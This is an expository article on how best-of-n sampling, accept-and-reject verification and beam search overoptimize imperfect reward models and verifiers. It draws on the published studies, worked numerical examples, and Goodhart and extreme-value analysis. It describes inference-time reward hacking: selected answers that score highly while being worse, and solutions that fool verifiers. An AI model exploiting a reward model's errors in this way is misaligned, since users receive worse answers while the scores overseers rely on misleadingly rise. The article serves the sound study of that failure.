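# Overoptimization of reward models and verifiers at inference time: what happens as sampling and search budgets grow

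## What is being maximized when a model samples many answers and keeps one?

Best-of-n sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model generates n answers to the same question, a second program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method works with any model that generates text, and the amount of compute is easy to adjust by changing n, which can be 4 or 4,000. The method maximizes the score, which stands in for something else, such as whether a solution is correct or whether a reader would like a summary. The larger n becomes, the more the result depends on how closely the two agree. When extra samples keep raising the score while the returned answers get worse, researchers call this overoptimization, or inference-time reward hacking.

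### Sampling and scoring

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a hundred attempts give essentially the same answer. The attempts differ at higher temperatures, such as the commonly used 0.7.

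Something must then choose among them. Often this is a reward model, a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how to train one. Their labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better summary. The researchers then adjusted the reward model to minimize, on average over all comparisons,

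−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

where r(x, y) is the score for post x and summary y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gap between two scores thus acts as a prediction about the labeller. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring summary. Only gaps enter the formula, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

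Such a score has several sources of error. Labellers disagree. In this project they matched the researchers' judgement 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. The reward model also learns unintended patterns. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The smaller of their two reward models scored the spoiled version higher about two times in three, and the larger one did so about one time in four.

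The *proxy reward* is the score that the selection procedure maximizes. The *true reward* is what that score is supposed to measure. The true reward is expensive to observe when it means human preference, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large reward model and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The large model is a *gold reward model*, which means that its score is treated as the true reward in the experiment. It can grade any number of answers cheaply.

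A *verifier* accepts or rejects an answer instead of scoring it. Examples include proof checkers, unit tests for code, and language models that judge correctness. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but unit tests can pass a program with a bug that no test covers, and a language model can accept an argument that is plausible but wrong.

The literature uses the word "verifier" loosely. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used it for models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest estimate, which makes their verifier a reward model in the terms used here. It was imperfect because its training labels depended only on the final number, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct.

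### Two ways to select

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which compares candidates with one another, from verification, which judges each candidate alone.

Taking the top score (best-of-n):

1. Draw n answers independently from the model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

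Accepting and rejecting:

1. Draw one answer and run the verifier on it.
2. If the verifier accepts, return the answer and stop.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to a limit of n attempts.
4. If nothing passes, return no answer, which counts as a failure.

Some systems draw all n answers first and pick at random among those that pass. The odds of success are the same as when a system keeps the first answer that passes. In a proof in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) points out that picking a passing answer at random is equivalent to shuffling the answers and taking the first that passes.

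Beam search scores answers before they are complete. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (the *beam width*), extends each by one step in several ways, and retains the highest-scoring extensions. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, which grades each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer.

Two verifier error rates are easy to confuse. The *acceptance rate on wrong answers*, usually called the "false-positive rate", is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The *error share among accepted answers* is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and its verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts all 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The error share among accepted answers is therefore 45 out of 145, or 31%, even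 though the acceptance rate on wrong answers is 5%.

### What more samples buy

The case for drawing many samples rests on *coverage*, also written pass@n, which is the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Coverage for a set of questions is the average of this value across the questions, and using the average p instead can be badly misleading. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts across 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

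Coverage is the accuracy a perfect selector would achieve, so it is an upper limit for any real selector. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, observe that any model that gives every text a nonzero probability reaches full coverage with unlimited samples. The selector still has to find the correct answer among those samples.

A different quantity describes how hard the selection pushes. Let p(y) be the probability that the model generates answer y, and q(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as the returned answers become less typical of the model. For best-of-n the standard formula is

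KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. It takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible answers by proxy reward and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n lands below u only if all n samples do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n).

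The KL divergence grows slowly with n. Stiennon and colleagues list 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, and the largest run by Gao and colleagues, with 60,000 samples, reaches only about 10. Once n is large, each doubling adds roughly 0.7 nats. Best-of-n therefore takes many samples to move far from the model's ordinary behaviour, which limits the damage a bad score can do at small n.

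*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) proved that log n − (n−1)/n, which papers had for years treated as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, is an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to generate the same answer twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long free-form text but false for one-word replies. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the proxy reward, reaches the highest true reward at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does,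 and also moves much further in KL as it overoptimizes.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how a proxy score that is accurate for most answers can still lead to a bad one being selected. Suppose that 99% of a model's answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that their proxy score equals their true quality. The other 1% have true quality 0 but contain a feature that the reward model overrates, so their proxy score is 2.

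Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.99^n. The best of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). If even one worthless answer is among the samples, it wins, and contributes nothing. Expected true quality is therefore

0.99^n × n/(n + 1)

and the mean proxy score is the same expression plus 2 × (1 − 0.99^n).

| n | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | Mean true quality if selection used quality itself |
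|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.822 | 0.908 |
| 30 | 1.24 | 0.716 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.362 | 0.990 |

True quality peaks at 0.822, with n = 9 and n = 10 exactly tied. The budget at which true reward is highest is called the *turning point*. Going from nine samples to ten raises the expected quality of the best ordinary answer from 9/10 to 10/11, a factor of 100/99, but it also multiplies the chance that no sample is worthless by 0.99, which exactly cancels the gain. Beyond ten samples, the gain from each additional ordinary answer keeps shrinking, while each additional sample still has a 1% chance of being worthless. At n = 100, the samples include a worthless answer 63% of the time, and the selected answer is on average worse than a single unselected sample, even though its proxy score is more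 than three times as high.

The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks two answers in the right order, and this one does very well. It errs only when exactly one of the two answers is worthless, so it orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers on 78% of the pairs in one comparison. But accuracy on random pairs is weak evidence of how well a reward model ranks the few answers it scores highest, and at large n only those answers matter.

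Two older ideas describe what happens when a model keeps the highest-scoring of many answers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest bid in an auction to exceed the item's worth, because the bidder who overestimates most is the most likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the winner's curse to the highest-scoring of n answers.

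The curse inflates the winning score, but that alone does not make more sampling harmful. In the example, the score is already inflated at n = 5, while quality is still rising. Khalaf and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for the stronger case where, beyond some threshold, true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence continue to rise.

### A fall or a ceiling

Accept-and-reject selection usually fails in a milder way. When the earlier model, which is right 10% of the time, is paired with the verifier that passes 5% of wrong answers, one attempt produces a correct accepted answer 10% of the time, up to ten attempts succeed 55% of the time, and up to a hundred succeed 69% of the time. The success rate levels off there, although coverage at a hundred attempts is above 99.99%. On any one question, the number of attempts doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that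 are right. More attempts only reduce the chance that nothing passes, and once that chance is negligible, they waste computation. They do harm only if a wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer.

As the number of samples grows, true quality can follow two distinct patterns. It can peak and then fall, which Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n, or rise to a ceiling, which Stroebl and colleagues studied with unit tests.

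The same procedure can produce different patterns. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, list four possible curves for best-of-n on questions with a definite right answer: accuracy can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Accuracy rises from one sample to two exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Whether it rises or falls at large n depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong. Accuracy can also level off, and Iyengar shows that it approaches the share of right answers among those at the very top of the score range. If the overrated answers in the worked example had an average quality of 0.5 instead of 0, true quality would still peak and decline, but it would level off at 0.5, about the same as with a single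 sample.

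## How does true quality change as the number of samples grows?

Researchers saw true quality peak and then fall as the number of samples grew, before anyone had a formula for the turning point. The earliest measurements come from two OpenAI projects, on summaries in 2020 and arithmetic problems in 2021. A much larger experiment measured the whole curve in 2022, and a September 2026 paper added a rule for how the peak depends on the reward model's training data.

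### Early measurements on summaries and arithmetic

Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that scores a summary by the wording it shares with a human-written one. They generated summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, used each score to pick the best of up to 2,048, and had people judge the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of three reward models, and it appeared to decline much faster afterwards.

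A weak score can become uninformative as the answers improve. ROUGE agreed with the labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from the ordinary model, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, when they came from a model trained on human feedback.

The same paper contains a more dramatic graph, for reinforcement learning against an earlier version of the reward model. Human preference rises and then falls until the reward model's score is anti-correlated with it. But one of the trained models had moved 250 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to get that far. The graph is therefore poor evidence about what happens with a few thousand samples.

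Arithmetic is easier to study because an answer key replaces the human judges. Cobbe and colleagues tested their verifiers on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, then had it rank increasing numbers of solutions at test time. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall, though the 100 solutions they usually ranked already gave most of the benefit. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

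In KL terms, 400 samples is only 5 nats. When several top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer, accuracy was best with the top three to five voting out of 100 solutions, and about the top 30 out of 3,200. Right answers must still have been common near the top of the ranking, even where the verifier ranked a wrong one first.

### Getting a whole curve from one pool of answers

Measuring best-of-1,000 directly takes 1,000 new answers for every data point. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains a method that needs fewer samples, which the later experiments rely on. The researcher draws one pool of N answers to a question and scores each with both the proxy and the true reward. The researcher then takes the answer the proxy scores highest in every possible subset of n answers, and averages the true rewards of those answers.

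Nobody has to list the subsets. Rank the pool by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. The answer at rank i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its share of wins is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the average true reward, weighted by these shares. With a pool of four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the top answer three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same four answers also give estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4.

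The method is least reliable at large n, where overoptimization would appear. As n approaches the pool size N, nearly all the weight falls on a few answers, and when n equals N, each question contributes only one answer. The estimates at this end of the curve are reliable only when averaged over many questions.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues set out to measure the curve precisely enough to fit a formula. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the prompts from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, which cover many kinds of everyday requests. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. It produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons by always marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of these for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller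 proxies but excluded them because both did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend.

Because reward scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that unselected answers averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gain of 0.5 means that best-of-n raised the average gold score by half a standard deviation.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed

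R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Both are positive and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, while noise in the proxy lowers α. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, for two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations.

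The location of the peak follows from setting the slope to zero. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

The maximum gain is α²/(4β), reached at a distance of d = α/(2β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at twice the distance, d = α/β.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of points, so a successful prediction is more convincing evidence for the formula than a good fit. The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. The extrapolation is smaller than it appears from the sample counts, because the curve is a parabola in d, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

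The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, but it bends enough that a straight line extrapolates badly. The formula can predict the true reward of the selected answer, but the experiment gave no equally reliable formula for the proxy score, or therefore for the gap between the two.

### A worked example

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats.

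| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at about 147 samples, but four samples already give 64% of the maximum gain and ten give 83%. The gain is within 5% of its maximum anywhere between 30 and 1,000 samples, so drawing seven times the optimal number wastes a lot of computation but loses very little quality.

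The number of samples at which true quality peaks is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move from 147 samples to about 380, though stopping at 147 would lose only 1% of the available gain. If β were half as large, the peak would move to 24 million samples.

The bottom row extrapolates to 400 times the largest number of samples drawn in the experiment. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because a parabola falls without limit, while the selected answer's true quality cannot be lower than the worst answer the model can produce.

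The smooth curve is also an average over many questions. Gao and colleagues print the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", in an experiment with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34, and the same sentence was selected at n = 1,000. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest in the series. The proxy score never fell. The gold score on a single question can thus rise, fall and rise again, and someone who watches only a few questions will probably not see the turning point.

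### How the proxy, its data and the policy change the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With the answering model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew, so the penalty for extra samples shrank. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

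More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, once there was enough of it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on the training loss from the previous section. New comparisons lowered the loss much more than repeated ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do clearly better than guessing, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup.

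They also tested whether reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of whether that loss came from model size or training data. They found what they call "weak evidence" for this in the gold scores at n = 1,000. Such a relationship would be useful because held-out loss is easy to measure. However, as the previous section's example showed, accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide errors in the few answers that score highest.

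The size of the answering model mattered less than expected. Against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, a 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. A comparison under reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. These comparisons covered only two answering-model sizes, too few to establish a trend.

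Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It covers much more KL divergence, so the two methods look very different when plotted against d, but they look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning begins with a wider gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that when the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally good. The proxy score is therefore a better measure than KL divergence for comparing how much optimization different methods have applied.

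### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Using a gold reward model makes a 60,000-sample experiment practical, but its scores are treated as true quality even when they are wrong. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so the experiment recorded an improvement where a human reader would have seen a wrong answer replace a correct one. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because they measured the mismatch between a proxy and its labels but not the further mismatch between the labels and what people want.

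Reward models also tend to resemble one another. In this experiment, the gold model and all the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they could easily make the same errors. When the gold model and a proxy both overrate an answer, the gold score does not fall.

The synthetic labels were also unusually clean, because the gold model's judgments are always consistent, while human labellers often disagree about which of two answers is better. All of this probably makes the synthetic proxies match their gold model more closely than real reward models match human preferences. If so, true human preference would start to fall sooner than the fitted curves suggest, though the experiment cannot show how much sooner.

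The results also come mostly from one set of prompts and one family of models. Gao and colleagues saw similarly shaped curves with WebGPT, which browses the web to answer questions. They warn that the trends might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### A 2026 law for the height of the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for the best gain that a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the selection procedure may spend, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

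√min(log M, K)

Either KL divergence or data limits true quality, whichever is scarcer. Allowing more KL divergence doesn't help when the data are insufficient to distinguish the best answers. Adding data doesn't help either if the procedure draws too few samples to use it.

This result comes from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt.

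The limit from K comes from a standard inequality in information theory, by which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains the early part of the 2022 curve, where the gain is close to αd, or α√K. It also means that if true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no selection procedure can have an α above √2, or about 1.41.

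The number of comparisons M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. No method can do better than choosing the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, whose expected advantage is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

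Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. If the allowed KL divergence is large enough, the gain is about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). For M = 300,000 and p = 1, the upper limit is 5.2 standard deviations and this method achieves about 3.6. When M is large, the two formulas differ by at most about a factor of √2, because the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm.

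To test the rule, they used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained versions of each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each version, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They then checked which function of M best fit these peak scores.

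For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten versions. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. The results were similar with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n. Exponential tilting gives every answer some chance of selection and favours those with higher proxy scores.

The abstract reports a fit of 97% to 99%, which is correct for noise-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, the fit was 95% to 96%. Peak gain clearly grows far more slowly than the data, but it is less clear that √log M is the right description. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the researchers could not statistically distinguish √log M from plain log M in any setting, although √log M fit significantly better for the two larger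 proxies with clean labels.

The distinction affects how much more data a team would need. To repeat the improvement from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000, the team would need 150 million comparisons (another 500-fold increase) if peak gain follows log M, or about 1.2 billion if peak gain follows √log M.

The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts. The simplified model also assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve, but the scores for four prompts that the researchers examined did not. All four were skewed, with a long tail of bad answers. The rule still fits the measured peaks, which suggests that it does not depend heavily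 on that assumption.

The 2022 formula describes how true quality rises and then falls as n increases for a single proxy, with α and β fitted to that proxy. The 2026 formula describes only how high the peak can be. For a fixed M, that height levels off as K grows, because the formula is based on the assumption that the procedure can stop before it reduces quality. A real best-of-n run that continues past the peak can still lose quality, as the 2022 formula describes.

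Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, the number of samples should then rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, but the rule is too loose to give a specific number. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, their achievable gain stops growing at about 2,100 samples, while their upper limit stops growing at about 1.6 million. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, either. In their experiments, they found each peak using gold scores, which a team deploying a reward model does not have.

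## Why does true quality fall instead of levelling off?

Errors in a reward model don't by themselves make extra samples harmful. If the errors were ordinary random noise, the same for good answers and bad ones, best-of-n would sometimes pick an answer that the noise had overrated, but it would still return better answers as n grew. For true quality to fall, as it did in the previous section, the highest scores must result mainly from the reward model's errors.

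### Random noise wastes effort but causes no fall

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy reward is its true quality X plus an independent error Z. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves), answers with score s have an average true quality of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and show that it also holds approximately when quality is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better.

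If true quality and noise both have a variance of 1, half of the proxy gain is real at every n. The best-scoring of 10 answers scores 2.18 above average and has a true quality of 1.09. The best-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.58 and has a true quality of 2.29, whereas a perfect scorer would pick an answer with a true quality of 3.24. Noise lowers true quality across the curve, but true quality still rises with n. Even if noise makes up 90% of the variance, true quality rises from 0.79 at n = 100 to 1.03 at n = 1,000.

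*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect *regressional Goodhart*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Bayesian statistics can correct for the effect by shrinking each score towards the average, which gives a more accurate estimate of quality. But if every score shrinks by the same fraction, the ranking stays the same and best-of-n returns the same answer.

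The formula predicts that true quality rises whenever the proxy score does, but in the 2022 experiment the gold scores fell while the proxy score was still rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection reaches unusual answers where the relationship between score and quality breaks down. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and a hard enough search finds answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

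### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Extremal Goodhart describes where the errors are, but it doesn't predict when quality will fall. Yano and colleagues derive a condition for questions with a definite right answer. If the model is right with probability p, about np of its n answers are right. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one.

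With two samples, accuracy improves when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. If q is the probability that it does, the gain over a single sample's accuracy, p, is p(1 − p)(2q − 1). For normally distributed scores, q is above one half when right answers have the higher mean score.

With many samples, the spread of the scores takes over. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

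μ + σ√(2 log m)

The multiplier on the standard deviation, √(2 log m), grows from 2.1 for 10 draws to 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million, while the mean's contribution stays fixed. With enough draws, the group of answers with the larger spread therefore produces the highest score, however low its mean.

The mean and the spread together determine which of the first section's four patterns, or phases, a question follows:

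| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

The second row shows overoptimization. The reward model gives most right answers consistently high scores, but its scores for wrong answers vary more, and a few are very high. Yano and colleagues found this pattern with most of the reward models they tested.

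In the second row, accuracy falls below the model's single-sample accuracy and continues towards zero, because at high enough scores nearly every answer is wrong. Even in the first row, accuracy improves slowly with an imperfect scorer. The chance of failure shrinks roughly like a power of n, whereas the chance that no sample is right shrinks exponentially.

The argument doesn't require normal distributions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the highest of many draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three standard distributions for nearly all commonly used continuous distributions. Which one it follows depends only on the upper tail (how quickly high values become rare). Yano and colleagues use this theory to find that accuracy tends to 100% if the right answers have the dominant tail and to 0% if the wrong ones do. If the two tails are closely matched, accuracy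 settles in between.

All of this applies to each question separately, so a benchmark average can look flat while accuracy rises towards 100% on some questions and falls towards zero on others.

### How many samples before wrong answers catch up?

Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one. With the subscripts c for correct and w for wrong,

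μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations that differ by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Because the ratio of the mean gap to the difference in standard deviations is squared and then exponentiated, a small error in estimating either standard deviation can change n* by orders of magnitude.

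Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate of the crossover, not of the n with the highest accuracy. They report that n* agreed well with the best n in simulations, but the two can differ greatly. The table below gives calculated accuracies for an invented question that the model answers correctly half the time. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean score of 0.

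| n | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.25 (n* ≈ 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 63% |

Accuracy peaks at about five samples, close to n*, when the standard deviation is 1.5, and at about 30 samples, a hundredth of n*, when it is 1.25. The peak has to come before the best right and best wrong answers tie, because a tie means an accuracy of about 50%, which a single sample already achieves here. Using the tie to estimate the peak therefore places the peak too late. The approximation √(2 log n) has the opposite effect, because it overstates the maxima and makes the estimated tie come too early. These errors nearly cancel when the standard deviation is 1.5, but not when it is 1.25.

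The example also shows why a very high score can be a bad sign. When the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, an answer that scores 1.8 is right 69% of the time, one that scores 3.5 is right half the time, and one that scores 5 is right only 12% of the time. Drawing more samples tends to raise the winning score, so past some point it makes the selected answer less likely to be right.

### Errors with heavy tails

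Quality can also fall when good and bad answers have the same error distribution, if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose a good answer has a true quality of 1 and a bad answer has a true quality of 0. To reach a score of 10, the good answer needs an error of at least 9 and the bad answer needs one of at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good answer is to reach a given score under three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x^(−2.5).

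| Score to reach | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 7 trillion | 2.7 | 1.09 |

If scoring errors are normally distributed, evidence of an answer's quality keeps getting stronger as its score rises. If they are exponentially distributed, the evidence stops getting stronger. If they follow a power law, the evidence weakens until it almost disappears, because an answer that needs an error of 30 to reach a given score is almost as likely to get it as an answer that needs an error of 29 to reach the same score.

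*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives how average quality changes as selection becomes stricter. When quality and errors are both normal, average quality rises steadily. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, it levels off. The paper's formula gives a plateau of 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and 0.58 if the average error is 1. With power-law errors, average quality rises and then falls back to the average of unselected answers.

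Quality can start to fall early, even when the score is highly correlated with it. For errors with long tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that selecting a smaller fraction of answers than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven answers. But the rule fails when quality also has a long tail. In one such example, the rule would put the limit at the best of 256 answers, but quality began to fall only at about the best of four million.

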